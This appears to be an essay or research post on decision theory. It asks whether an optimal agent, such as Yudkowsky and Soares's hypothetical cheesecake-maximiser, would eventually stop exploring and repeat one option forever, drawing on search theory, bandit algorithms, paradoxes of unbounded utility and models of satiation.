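Weitzman's example is a company looking for a cheaper way to make a product, with two technologies it could develop. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The interest rate is 10 percent per period. The company should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, faster and less risky. Alpha would also be worth more if the company could develop only one of them, at 55.5 compared with 19.7 for omega.

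Starting with omega is worth 56.3 in total, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha, because the company may not have to develop both. Omega succeeds one time in five, and the company then has no use for alpha. If omega fails, the company can still develop alpha.

Weitzman's rule finds this order without comparing whole plans. Each box gets a reservation price z, the size of a prize in hand that would make the agent indifferent between stopping and opening that one box:

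z = −c + d × E[max(X, z)],

where c is the fee, X is the prize in the box and d is the discount for the delay. Alpha's reservation price is 55.8 and omega's is 58.0. The agent always opens the box with the highest reservation price next, and stops when its best prize exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. With no delay, the reservation price is the same index that put the long shot first in Scully and Terenin's example.

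Prizes below the reservation price z don't affect it, so making a box's bad outcomes worse doesn't change when the agent should open it. More spread at the top raises the reservation price. A cheesecake-eater following this rule would start with strange recipes that have a small chance of being superb and leave the reliably good ones for later.

Weitzman warns that the rule depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The rule doesn't allow for a deadline, for collecting rewards during the search, or for boxes whose contents give clues about other boxes, and the cheesecake-eater's problem probably has all three. Even a modest change to the model can take away the rule's simplicity. Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik (2025) let the agent pay a reduced fee to open a box partially, and prove that the resulting problem is computationally hard.

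### When the agent doesn't know the spread

A real searcher rarely knows how good the options are in general. In *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, Rothschild (1974) studies a shopper who knows which prices are possible but not how common each is, and who learns from every quote.

This shopper may not have a simple cutoff. Suppose a diner is in one of two towns but doesn't know which. In the first, every restaurant scores 5. In the second, half score 6 and half score 10. If the first restaurant the diner tries scores 5, the diner should settle there, because all the others are the same. If it scores 6, the diner should keep looking, even though 6 is better than 5, because half the restaurants in that town score 10. Rothschild shows that a cutoff does exist when the shopper's beliefs take a standard form called a Dirichlet distribution, in which each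 quote adds to the count for that price.

As the shopper sees more high prices, they generally become discouraged and more willing to accept them. Rothschild proves that the number of searches has a finite limit, whatever prices the shopper sees. By that limit, the shopper has either bought something or become willing to accept any price.

Early experience provides little evidence about very rare options, which may matter most. Suppose an agent with a million periods left has tried 1,000 options, and their qualities all look uniform between 0 and 1. One option in a million might still have a quality of 1,000. If so, the agent had a 99.9 percent chance of missing such options so far, and its results are almost no evidence against them. Each new try would then add an average of about 1,000 to the total from later periods and give up about half a unit today. The agent should therefore try at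 least one more option if it thinks the chance that such options exist is more than about one in 2,000. Two agents with identical experience could reasonably stop at very different times because they began with different beliefs about extreme options.

### When each try is noisy

If one taste isn't enough to judge a recipe, the agent must choose between tasting a promising one again and trying a new one. Berry and colleagues study this choice with an endless supply of options. Each try of an option either succeeds or fails, and the option's success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

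A simple strategy is to drop an option as soon as it fails. The agent's share of failures then falls towards zero, but only like 1/ln n, where n is the horizon, so it is still about 7 percent for a million periods. The agent eventually drops even an option that has succeeded thousands of times in a row. Berry and colleagues fix this by having the agent settle on the first option that achieves √n successes in a row. For a million periods, that is a run of 1,000, which one option in 1,001 produces. The agent has about √n failures while searching and at most about √n afterwards, so its share of failures is at most about 2/√n, or 0.2 percent. They also prove that no strategy can get below √(2/n), or 0.14 percent.

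Chan and Hu (2018) report in *Infinite Arms Bandit* that Bonald and Proutière came arbitrarily close to this lower limit in 2013. The 2013 method uses a short test to reject bad options and a longer one to reject mediocre ones.

Noise adds surprisingly little to the agent's losses here. Over n periods, an agent that learns an option's quality in one try loses about √n in total compared with always having a perfect option, or 1,000 in a million periods. With noise, the minimum loss is √(2n), or about 1,414. An agent has no reason to reject an option before it has failed at least once, so it loses at least one unit on each option it rejects, whereas an agent that sees quality directly loses only half a unit on average. Success and failure are especially easy to learn from, though, because nearly perfect options hardly ever fail. Chan and Hu point out that if rewards vary by a fixed amount even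 for the best options, measuring a shortfall of size s takes more than about 1/s² tries instead of 1/s, which for a shortfall of a thousandth means a million tries instead of a thousand.

Chan and Hu's method sets a target failure rate and keeps an option as long as its true rate could plausibly be below the target. The best target equals the average loss per period under the optimal strategy, so the agent keeps an option only if it might do better than the whole search does on average. In their simulations with 100,000 periods, this method had about 504 failures, compared with 618 for settling on an option after a long enough run of successes and 8,955 for dropping every option at its first failure.

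The target depends on the spread of quality, but an agent that doesn't know the spread can estimate the target from its losses so far. In the same simulations, estimating it raised failures only from 504 to 531, though the agent still knew that a perfect option never fails and that nearly perfect options exist. *Adaptive Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* (Pilliat, 2025) allows for spreads with no maximum. It also notes an earlier proof that an agent maximising total reward cannot fully adapt to an unknown spread, even within very simple families of spreads.

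Pilliat therefore asks how good an option the agent can identify after a given number of tries, ignoring what it earns along the way. In each period of the proposed method, the agent draws a random number K and plays the most promising of the first K options. Small values of K make it test familiar options further, and large ones make it try something new. When the options' values follow a power law with tail exponent a, the guarantee shows that noise of size ζ hardly matters after many more than ζ^a tries. With noise of size 10 and an exponent of 2, that means many more than 100 tries. The noise matters less because the gap between the best options found and the rest keeps growing, which makes the best ones easy to recognise.

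An option may also get worse after the agent has settled on it. Suk and Kim's agent tracks its total shortfall from a perfect reward and starts a new search among fresh options if the shortfall grows faster than it should when nothing is changing. If the quality of options is uniformly distributed and there are L changes over T periods, the agent's regret is at most about √((L + 1) × T), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is about ten times as large with 99 changes as with none. Suk and Kim also show that only declines make the problem harder, so the agent doesn't need to detect improvements in its current option.

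### When good options run out

The calculations so far assume that the thousandth new option is as likely to be good as the first. That assumption fails if the agent tries the most promising options early, as a cook might with recipes.

In *Bandits with Dynamic Arm-acquisition Costs*, Kalvit and Zeevi (2022) study a search among good and inferior options, where the chance that a new option is good falls over time or with each new option tried. They prove that if these chances add up to a finite total, every strategy has regret that grows in proportion to the horizon. With chances of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, for example, the agent has an even chance of never finding a good option, however long it searches. After ten failures, its chance of ever finding one is 1 in 12. If the chances fall more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they add up to infinity and the agent is certain to find a good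 option eventually. The chance that it is still searching after 999 tries is 1 in 1,000.

When the agent should search also depends on why the good options disappear. If they disappear over time, as when skilled workers leave a hiring platform, the agent has to search early, but if each new try uses them up, it loses nothing by waiting.

The search is much shorter if options come in only a few kinds. *Complexity Analysis of a Countable-armed Bandit Problem* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2023) considers an endless supply of options of K kinds, where the agent knows K. If the agent could see an option's quality at once, it would try new options until it had seen every kind, then settle on the best. With ten equally common kinds, this takes 29 tries on average, whether the horizon is a million periods or a billion. When feedback is noisy, regret grows with the logarithm of the horizon, as it does for a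 fixed list of options.

### Aiming for good enough

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon used the word satisficing for seeking a good enough option rather than the best one. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy analyse the idea for bandit problems in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018). They argue that finding the best option can take far more information than finding one nearly as good, and that an agent with limited time or patience may lose a lot by insisting on the best.

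They illustrate this with Thompson sampling, a popular method that goes back to Thompson's 1933 work. In each period, the agent draws one possible version of the world at random from its current beliefs, then chooses the option that would be best in that version. This works well with a few options. But with endless options whose quality is spread uniformly between 0 and 1, every version of the world contains an untried option better than any the agent has found, so the agent tries a new option every period and earns 0.5 on average. Russo and Van Roy's variant looks for an option within some tolerance of the best, and repeats a known option if it is close enough.

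The best tolerance depends on the horizon. Suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the agent has a million periods, and one try reveals an option's quality. With a tolerance of 0.1, the agent stops after about ten tries and then loses 0.05 per period on average, or 50,000 in total. With a tolerance of 0.00001, it finds an almost perfect option but needs about 100,000 tries, and it also loses about 50,000. With a tolerance of 0.001, it loses only about 1,000. This matches Feynman's rule, since a tolerance of 0.001 almost exactly maximises the total.

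Seeking the best option makes more sense when there are few options and plenty of time. Suppose an agent has two options with success rates of 0.8 and 0.76, and would be satisfied with either. If it settles on the worse one, it loses an average of 40,000 successes over a million periods. An agent that keeps checking needs to try the worse option about 2,900 times, according to Lai and Robbins's formula, and loses about 120 successes on average.

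In all these cases, the agent satisfices to get a higher total, so its standard rises as its horizon grows. An agent whose objective is just an adequate cheesecake would instead stop searching at the first adequate one, no matter how many galaxies it had left.

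## What if there is no limit to how good an option can be?

Even when there is no limit to how good an option can be, an agent still settles on one if each improvement takes longer to find than the last. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) studies a problem where improvements never get smaller or harder to find, and concludes that an optimal agent would explore forever.

### Guessing the digits of pi

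One example is a game between a geometry teacher and a student who doesn't know the digits of pi. Each day the student may recite a sequence of digits of any length. The teacher pays the student if every digit is right and fines the student if any digit is wrong. Both the payment and the fine grow with the length of the sequence. The student exploits by reciting the longest sequence they know is right, and explores by adding a guess at the next digit.

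The formal version replaces pi with a hidden sequence of whole numbers, chosen so that the next guess always has the same chance of being right, however many have failed. Suppose this chance is one in four, so that each digit takes four tries on average, and suppose the payment doubles with each digit. An agent that knows k digits can then collect 2^k in every round. The fine for a wrong guess at the next digit is

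(α + 1)/(τ − 1) × α^k,

where α is the factor by which the payment grows and τ is the average number of tries. With α = 2 and τ = 4 the fine is 2^k, so a wrong guess costs exactly what exploitation would have paid.

Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. An agent that knows no digits can collect 1 per round, which is worth 10 in total. If it looks for the next digit first, its higher income starts later, and the delay multiplies the value of that income by an average of

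γ/((1 − γ)τ + γ) = 0.9/1.3, or about 0.69.

But the income is twice as large, so each further digit multiplies its discounted value by about 1.38. A plan to find N digits and then settle is worth 2 + 8 × 1.385^N, including the fines and payments along the way. That is 13 for one digit, 209 for ten and about 5,400 for twenty. Whatever N the agent picks, a larger one would be better.

An agent that never settles loses heavily on average. In each round of exploring, it has a 1/4 chance of gaining 2 × 2^k and a 3/4 chance of losing 2^k, so its average loss is a quarter of 2^k. These losses grow faster than discounting shrinks them. The agent's discounted total averages about −50 by the time it has found ten digits, and about −1,340 by twenty digits.

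With the same payments, an agent impatient enough to have a discount factor below 5/6 gets more value from settling at once than from looking for one more digit and then settling.

### Comparing strategies with infinite totals

Some strategies in this game have an infinite expected total, so an agent can't choose between them by picking the largest total. Arumugam and colleagues compare running totals instead. They call a strategy discounted-overtaking optimal if, for any rival strategy and any positive margin, there is a time after which its expected discounted total never trails the rival's by more than that margin.

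They prove that neither a strategy that always explores nor one that stops exploring is ever optimal in this sense. But when rewards are bounded, they argue that an agent that exploits once should exploit forever. Exploiting doesn't change what the agent knows, so if it was the best choice before, it still is.

The two theorems seem to leave only strategies that keep mixing exploration and exploitation. With the numbers used here, though, none of those is optimal either. Let v be the value of an agent's plan from the next round on, measured in units of what it can collect by exploiting now. In an optimal plan v must be at least 10, because the agent could get that by settling. Exploiting in this round and then following the plan is worth 1 + 0.9v. If the agent explores in this round instead and then follows the same plan, a success doubles everything that comes later, so the expected value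 is

1/4 × (2 + 1.8v) + 3/4 × (−1 + 0.9v) = 1.125v − 0.25.

This is better by at least 1, so any plan that includes a round of exploitation would improve if the agent explored in that round instead and carried on as before. Applying this improvement to every round produces the agent that always explores, which does worst of all. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that an optimal strategy in their sense may not always exist.

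### Does the agent have to randomise?

The third theorem concerns a finite number of rounds without discounting. For every horizon, some strategy that exploits with a fixed probability p in each round, and otherwise explores, is at least as good as any other strategy. Arumugam and colleagues conjecture, with only an outline of a proof, that the best p approaches (α + 1)/(α + τ) as the horizon grows. With doubling payments and four tries per digit, this limit is one half, so the agent would explore in about half of all rounds, even over very long horizons.

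One half is a break-even point. Suppose an agent finds its kth digit, recites the sequence twice more, and then looks for the next digit. It collects 2^k three times and makes three wrong guesses on average, with a fine of 2^k for each, so on average the payments equal the fines.

But an agent that randomises in every round breaks even at a different point. With k digits known, it collects 2^k with probability p, and with probability 1 − p it explores and loses a quarter of 2^k on average. It therefore expects to gain whenever p is above one fifth. Its expected total over T rounds is

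(4p/(1 − p) − 1) × ((1 + (1 − p)/4)^T − 1).

Over a long horizon, the growth rate matters most, and more exploration raises it. The best p is about 0.25 for 100 rounds and 0.205 for 1,000, and it approaches 0.2 as the number of rounds grows, so the conjecture fails in this case.

The theorem has a problem too. It claims that the best mix is at least as good as any other strategy, but the proof looks for the best strategy only among those that explore at a constant rate. Other strategies do much better over 100 rounds:

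| Strategy | Average total over 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Always explore | −4.9 billion |
| Always exploit, knowing no digits | 100 |
| Explore half the time at random | 390,000 |
| Explore 75% of the time at random (the best fixed mix) | 9.7 million |
| Explore until 23 digits are known, then settle | at least 58 million |
| Explore until six rounds remain, then settle | 6.4 billion |

The last strategy is optimal. Compared with exploiting, a round of exploring gives up 1.25 times the current payment and raises the value of all later rounds by a quarter on average. It is worthwhile if the later rounds are worth more than five current payments, which is true until six rounds remain. (The averages owe a lot to rare lucky runs. An ordinary run of this strategy finds 23 or 24 digits and earns tens of millions.)

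So randomising helps in this game only if the agent has to treat every round alike. An agent that knows the deadline can use a clock, or it can ignore the clock and count digits. Even with no last round, it could explore on a regular schedule, such as reciting each new sequence three times before looking for the next digit.

With a known deadline, the optimal agent explores first and settles afterwards, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but it settles extremely late. If tastiness behaved like the payments in this game, an agent with enough matter for 10^50 cheesecakes would use all but the last six for experiments.

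Arumugam and colleagues suggest that a language model answering a single prompt may be in a similar position, because a better answer might always exist. They infer that it should keep offering some untested answers. But the absence of a best answer isn't enough to support this. In their game, each improvement is also as easy to find as the last and just as large in proportion, which may well not be true of answers to a prompt.

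### Waiting forever

Philosophers had long known a simpler version of this problem. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints a puzzle that John Pollock published in 1983 about a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever. When should its owner drink it? Waiting is better on any given day, but an owner who always waits never drinks the wine.

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe a crueller version. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. Each evening, as the man leaves Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. Every offer looks good, so he accepts them all and spends eternity in Hell.

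*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern, in which a sequence of choices keeps getting better but the choice at its limit is far worse than the value the sequence approaches. The digits game fits this pattern closely, because settling after N digits is worth more as N grows, while never settling brings unlimited losses.

Arntzenius and colleagues think the man's mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. To show that the problem can remain without this mistake, they imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, she must leave the Garden. Whichever other pieces she eats, she is better off eating any given piece as well. If she reasons this way about every piece, she eats them all and has to leave.

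If Eve chooses all her pieces at once, they argue, she has no best choice. A million pieces is better than a thousand, but neither is uniquely rational. If she chooses one piece at a time, the result depends on whether she can bind herself to a plan. If she can, she might commit to taking a million pieces. If she can't, and is sure that taking one piece won't affect her later choices, rationality requires her to take every piece. On their view, she is then punished for being unable to bind herself, though none of her choices was irrational.

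The agent in the digits game needs to bind itself for the same reason. Suppose it plans to settle after ten digits. When it finds the tenth, it faces the same choice as at the beginning, except that all the amounts are 1,024 times larger. If looking for another digit was worthwhile at the beginning, it still is. So the agent now has a reason to abandon its plan, even though its preferences haven't changed and it has learned nothing surprising.

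Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, holds that ruin of this kind counts against a decision rule. If Meacham is right, a rule that leads an agent to search forever is defective, even if the agent could have escaped by binding itself.

Stuart Armstrong offers a more practical answer in *Naturalism versus unbounded or unmaximisable*. A finite mind can carry out only a limited range of strategies, so one of them must be its best strategy. For example, the man in Purgatory could count the days and refuse the next offer when he is about to lose count. A mind with more memory could hold out longer and gain more. Armstrong concedes that an agent probably won't find its best strategy. Still, even an agent with endless options has a reason to settle at some point, because it might search forever if it tries a strategy too complicated for it to carry out.

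### Limits on time, matter and outcomes

The simplest way to get the agent to settle again is to assume that time is limited. In the digits game this works if the agent knows the deadline, but knowing only that the game will end some day isn't enough. If the game has a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, an agent that doesn't otherwise discount the future makes the same calculations as one with a discount factor of 0.9, and each further digit is still worth finding.

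Limited matter puts a ceiling on the payments themselves. If each unit of payment required one atom, the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could cover one round's payment for up to 265 digits. An agent with γ = 0.9 would reach this ceiling after about 1,060 rounds on average and then settle. This assumes that value requires matter in fixed proportion and that the agent is certain of the limit.

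Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, doubts that we can have such certainty. The argument is usually aimed at the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2^n with probability 1/2^n for every positive whole number n, and so has an infinite expected payoff. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that nobody could honestly offer this gamble, since it would take "an indefinitely large bank". Goodsell answers that the bank needn't be reliable, because the expected payoff is still infinite if the chance of payment falls slowly enough as the prize grows. Goodsell also thinks it rash to make decision theory depend on physics that might turn out to be different.

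A related reply is that the number of possible outcomes is limited. In a comment on Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), one reader suggests multiplying the greatest possible density of data by the volume of space and time that a person could affect before the universe runs down. If both are finite, only finitely many distinguishable futures are possible, and one of them must be at least as good as all the others. The argument assumes that physics sets these limits and that physically identical futures are equally good. Even then, it shows only that a best future exists. There would be so many possible futures that an agent could still spend nearly all its time finding better ones.

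### Bounded and unbounded utility

The remaining reply is that the limit lies in what the agent values. Utility measures how much an outcome matters to a decision, so a half chance of utility 2 is worth as much as a certain utility of 1. Goodsell calls utility unbounded if, for any probability, however small, some outcome is good enough that this chance of it outweighs a certain utility of 1. Every outcome may still have a finite utility.

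With bounded utility, the agent in the digits game can settle early. Suppose that knowing k digits is worth 1 − 1/2^k per round and that a wrong guess is worth nothing. Each new digit then halves the distance to the maximum of 1. The agent should settle after two digits at γ = 0.9 and after five at γ = 0.99.

Bounding utility doesn't give an agent a reason to settle for an option if it loses nothing by waiting. Armstrong imagines a being that asks an agent for any number r above zero, gives it 1 − r units of utility, and compensates it for the time spent choosing. Utility never exceeds 1, but halving r always gives a better result. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that a bound at least allows useful advice in such cases, since an agent that picks a tiny r could gain almost nothing by picking a smaller one. In the digits game, by contrast, an agent that explores gives up the payment it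 could have collected.

Whether an agent's utility should be bounded is a separate question. Goodsell defends unbounded utility with an argument from the philosopher Vann McGee. Suppose happy lives add to utility only up to a limit, and that n happy lives already come very close to it. Now compare two gambles, each decided by a fair coin:

- On heads, a world has one happy person, who gets an extra chocolate bar. On tails, 100n people are born, but only n of them live happily and the rest die painlessly as babies.

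- On heads, the one happy person gets no chocolate bar. On tails, all 100n people live happily.

If n is large enough, an agent with bounded utility prefers the gamble with the chocolate bar, because the other 99n lives add almost nothing to its utility. Goodsell finds this ridiculous. A defender of bounded utility could reply that our intuitions about such numbers are unreliable, but would still have to accept that saving nearly everyone can matter less than a chocolate bar.

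Unbounded utility causes its own problems, because a strategy can have infinite expected value even when every possible outcome has a finite value. Suppose the agent in the digits game settles with probability 1/4 after each new digit. It is certain to settle eventually. With each further digit, the chance of getting that far falls by a quarter, but the value of settling there grows by about 38 percent, so the strategy's expected value is infinite. As Goodsell notes of the St Petersburg gamble, an agent that accepts such a prospect is certain to be disappointed, because the prospect is better than every outcome it could lead to.

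Christiano derives a contradiction from this kind of difficulty, using an endless series of prizes in which each prize is worth less than a half chance of the next one and a half chance of nothing. One lottery gives nothing with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, and so on. A second lottery replaces each prize with a half chance of the next, and replaces nothing with a half chance of the first prize. Every replacement is an improvement, so the second lottery should be better. But both lotteries give every prize with the same probability, so the lottery would have to be better than itself.

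Christiano calls rejecting unbounded utility by far the easiest way out, but doubts that people can simply reject a preference they have. Another way out is to deny that infinitely many improvements must add up to an improvement. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas find problems both with chasing ever-smaller chances of ever-larger gains and with refusing to. Refusing can require implausibly extreme caution, and can make the best choice depend on what happened in remote parts of the universe that the agent can't affect.

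Goodsell's *Decision theory unbound* (2024) aims to show that unbounded utility is compatible with a desirable decision theory. Under a consistent theory of this kind, settling after twenty digits in the digits game would be better than settling after ten. But the theory couldn't determine when the agent should settle, because a larger number of digits would always be better.

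## Would an optimal agent repeat the same thing forever?

An agent that has finished searching could still rotate among its ten favourite cheesecakes. Yudkowsky and Soares's cheesecake-eater doesn't, because it values the future as the number of cheesecakes multiplied by their tastiness. On that measure, another slice of the best recipe adds more than a slice of the second best, however many slices have come before. Most people don't value food this way, and a perfectly rational agent doesn't have to either.

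### Boredom as a means or an end

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay on boredom contrasts people with a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The maximiser might spend a long time gathering resources before it makes any paperclips. It never gets bored with a method, and switches only when it finds a better one.

Yudkowsky thinks people are different because of how they evolved. Boredom usefully made our ancestors explore, but we now want novelty even when it has no further use, much as people enjoy sex while using contraception. By novelty he means learning something, so changing the colour of a few pixels doesn't make a video game level new. People don't want novelty in everything. They don't mind breathing or obeying the same laws of physics every day, and few would want to tire of thinking or of valuing other minds. They want variety in what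 lies between, such as games and projects. Yudkowsky gave an evolved alien species a medium chance of sharing this desire, and a paperclip maximiser a low one.

Some readers doubted that a dislike of repetition is common even among humans, since many people happily play one racing game thousands of times or do the same job for decades. Others replied that these activities vary more than they seem to from outside, because the opponents and problems keep changing.

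A more basic objection is that boredom helps with almost any goal. An agent that keeps doing something unproductive will fail, so an efficient agent should move on when an activity stops advancing its goal. A gold-mining machine would tire of research that never led to more gold, though not of digging up gold itself. Human boredom is similarly selective, since people rarely tire of food in general. If this is right, designers don't need to build in boredom, because any capable agent will act as if it gets bored.

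Yudkowsky agrees that an efficient agent explores, but only until further search would lose it more than it gains. The miner's boredom makes it leave poor sites for the best one it knows, where it stays as long as the gold lasts. The critic who raised the objection conceded that the paperclip maximiser repeats itself because it has exhausted its search. Both therefore expect an agent to repeat itself once it has no reason to keep searching, but they disagree about whether it would reach that point.

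Some critics think an optimal agent would never repeat the same thing forever. A paperclip maximiser would face hard problems in mathematics and engineering, and some classes of mathematical problem have no general method of solution, so there would always be more to work on. But the agent has a reason to solve a problem only if the solution is likely to yield more paperclips than the agent forgoes by working on it. Chess suggests that useful problems can run out. Computers have worked out the best moves for positions with only a few pieces left, and a player with access to them has nothing to explore. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* adds that the cheesecake-eater needn't stagnate technologically, because it would have tried every technology with the slightest chance of helping before it settled into repetition.

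Rivals could keep the paperclip maximiser exploring. If other intelligent beings keep changing their strategies, it has to keep adapting, just as an agent has to keep checking options whose value changes over time.

Efficient search can also look like boredom. In a pattern called a Lévy flight, a searcher makes many short moves and an occasional very long one, so it seems to lose interest in one area and leave for another. This can be a good way to find scattered food. But a forager has to keep searching because it eats what it finds, while an agent can use the same recipe again.

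There may be no best moment if quality has no limit, and an agent might not recognise one if it exists. But an agent can settle without recognising the best option, because it stops exploring once it expects to lose more than it gains from another try.

A different argument for boredom in AI systems is that language models can get stuck repeating a single word, because each word they choose depends partly on the words already written, so one repetition makes another more likely. An agent built on such a model needs some way to break these loops, over months as well as within a sentence, and this might amount to a kind of boredom. But it needn't prevent deliberate repetition, and if it did, an agent that wanted only tasty cheesecake would have a reason to switch it off.

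An agent that values novelty for its own sake may still settle on one option unless it values novelty a great deal. Feynman's diner, with a million meals left and dish quality uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, stops trying new dishes after about 1,000. A bonus of 0.1 for each new dish extends the search to only about 1,100 dishes, and a bonus of 0.49 extends it to about 7,000. With a bonus of 0.5, the diner never settles, because a new dish plus its bonus is then worth as much on average as repeating a perfect dish.

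### Does value have to add up over time?

Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalised in the 1940s, requires an agent's choices between gambles to be consistent in certain ways. An agent that meets these conditions acts as if it maximised the expected utility of the outcome. An outcome can be a single cheesecake or everything the agent will ever eat. In the second case, the agent can consistently prefer a varied diet to a repetitive one.

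Suppose an agent eats one treat a day. Treat A is worth 10 when rested (not eaten the day before) and 5 when repeated. Treat B is worth 8 when rested and 4 when repeated. Over two days, starting with both treats rested, the totals are as follows.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 15 |
| A | B | 18 |
| B | A | 18 |
| B | B | 12 |

The agent can't get these totals by giving each treat a fixed value on each day and adding the two values. If it could, the first and last rows would add up to the same amount as the middle two, but the first and last add up to 27 and the middle two add up to 36.

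The same difference appears in the agent's choices between gambles. Suppose one coin toss gives it A on both days or B on both days, and another gives it A then B or B then A. Both gambles offer an even chance of A or B on each day, so an agent that valued each day separately would be indifferent between them. This agent's expected utility is 13.5 for the first gamble and 18 for the second, so preferring the second is consistent with expected utility theory.

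In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans identified further conditions that make an agent's total value a discounted sum. The most important one here is that the agent's preferences about some periods don't depend on what happens in the others. The agent in the example violates this condition, because it prefers B on the first day if it will eat A on the second, and A on the first day if it will eat B on the second. Another condition is that the agent's ranking of plans stays the same if it postpones them all by one period and fills the gap in the same way. With these and some technical conditions, total value takes the form

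u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …,

where xₜ is what the agent chooses in period t, u gives its value and γ is the discount factor.

This formula implies endless repetition if the same options are always available and the agent has finished learning about them. Each choice then affects only its own term in the sum, so the agent gets the highest total by choosing the option with the highest u every time. Other preferences can lead to the same behaviour. For example, an agent that cares only about its worst meal also has no reason to switch from the best recipe.

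Expected utility theory can accommodate almost any behaviour if outcomes are described in enough detail. For example, an agent that seems inconsistent because it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A could be maximising utility if it cares which alternatives it turned down. We therefore can't use the theory alone to predict whether a superintelligence would seek variety. That depends on what the superintelligence values, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume an answer when they specify the cheesecake-eater's preferences.

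### Options that recover with rest

Eating A every day yields 10 on the first day and 5 on every later day. Alternating between A and B yields 10 and 8, or 9 per day on average. No other plan does better in the long run, because two consecutive days can't yield more than 18 in total.

The agent here still adds up its enjoyment, but how much it enjoys a treat depends on what it ate the day before. So total value can equal number times quality if quality is assessed separately for each helping, but the cheesecake argument only works if every helping of the same recipe has the same quality.

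An agent that takes whichever treat is worth more today will also alternate, since a rested B is worth more than a repeated A. But if a repeated A were worth 8.5, this agent would eat A every day and get 8.5, although alternating would still give it an average of 9. It would never let A recover, because skipping A would give it 0.5 less today and it ignores the larger gain tomorrow.

Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, study the same problem for systems that recommend things such as music. A listener tires of a song played repeatedly and enjoys it more after a break. In their model, each option has a satiation level s that starts at zero. After each round, the new level is

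ρ × (s + 1) if the agent has just chosen the option, and ρ × s if it hasn't.

Here ρ is the fraction of satiation that remains from one round to the next. The option's reward is b − λs, where b is its reward at zero satiation and λ sets how much satiation lowers the reward. With b = 10, ρ = 1/2 and λ = 6, repeating one option yields rewards of 10, 7, 5.5 and 4.75 in the first four rounds, and the reward then approaches 4.

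Liu and colleagues prove that if all the options have the same b, ρ and λ, and there is no randomness, the best policy is to cycle through them in a fixed order. The agent can follow this policy without knowing b, ρ or λ. With the values above, lengthening the cycle raises the long-run reward quickly at first, and then hardly at all.

| Options in the cycle | Long-run reward per round |
|---|---|
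| 1 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 8.00 |
| 3 | 9.14 |
| 4 | 9.60 |
| 10 | 9.99 |

A cheesecake-eater with these tastes would look for a fairly short list of recipes. Suppose it has enough matter for 10^50 cheesecakes and can find any number of equally good recipes by giving up ten units of reward for each. Each new recipe adds about half as much to the reward per round as the one before, so the agent should stop at about 165. If it had to give up a million times as much reward for each recipe, it should still find about 145. It would then repeat the same list until the end of time. It would have stopped exploring without settling on a single option, and the future would still look very repetitive to a human.

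Planning becomes harder when the options differ, because the agent may need to use a worse option while a better one recovers. Liu and colleagues suggest planning a block of rounds at a time. If the horizon is T rounds and each block contains about √T of them, the total loss compared with perfect planning grows no faster than √T, so the average loss per round approaches zero as T grows.

Immorlica and Kleinberg (2018), in *Recharging Bandits*, assume that an option's expected reward rises with the time since the agent last chose it, and that each extra round of rest adds no more than the one before. Then an agent that knows the rewards and always takes the highest one available gets at least half of the best possible total. *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (2023) reports that Immorlica and Kleinberg also found a planning method that can get as close to the best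 total as desired, given more computation.

The guarantee of half can fail if recovery is slow at first and then sudden. Suppose an option is worth 1 after a round of rest and 0.01 without it, and the only alternative is worth nothing. An agent that always takes the higher reward never rests the option and gets about 0.01 per round, but it could average 0.5 by choosing the option every other round. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021) shows that such an agent can do arbitrarily badly when rewards can recover this way.

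Different recovery times also cause clashes. If the agent wants to eat one treat every second day and another every third day, both will eventually be due on the same day, and one must wait. When options are unavailable while they recover, finding the best schedule is computationally hard even if the agent knows every reward and recovery time.

An agent that tires of options permanently has a much stronger reason to explore. Suppose the quality of new recipes is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each helping of a recipe is worth half as much as the one before, however long the agent waits. A second helping is worth at most 0.5, which is the average value of a new recipe, so the agent never has a reason to repeat a recipe while new ones remain. If it runs out of new recipes, each meal will eventually be worth almost nothing.

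### Does an identical repetition add anything?

An agent might avoid satiation by erasing its memory of earlier cheesecakes, or by creating a new eater for each one. The minds in Yudkowsky's interview, which all live through the same exciting moment, needn't feel bored either. If a future of such repetition is still worse than a varied one, the reason must be that repeating an identical experience adds less value even when nobody is tired of it.

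One possible reason not to repeat the same thing forever is that exact repetitions don't produce additional experiences. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences, a view he calls Duplication, or share one, which he calls Unification. Unification also covers copies that exist at different times, so it implies that your brain could stop producing experience tonight because it had entered a sequence of states that had already occurred in another brain, perhaps in a distant galaxy.

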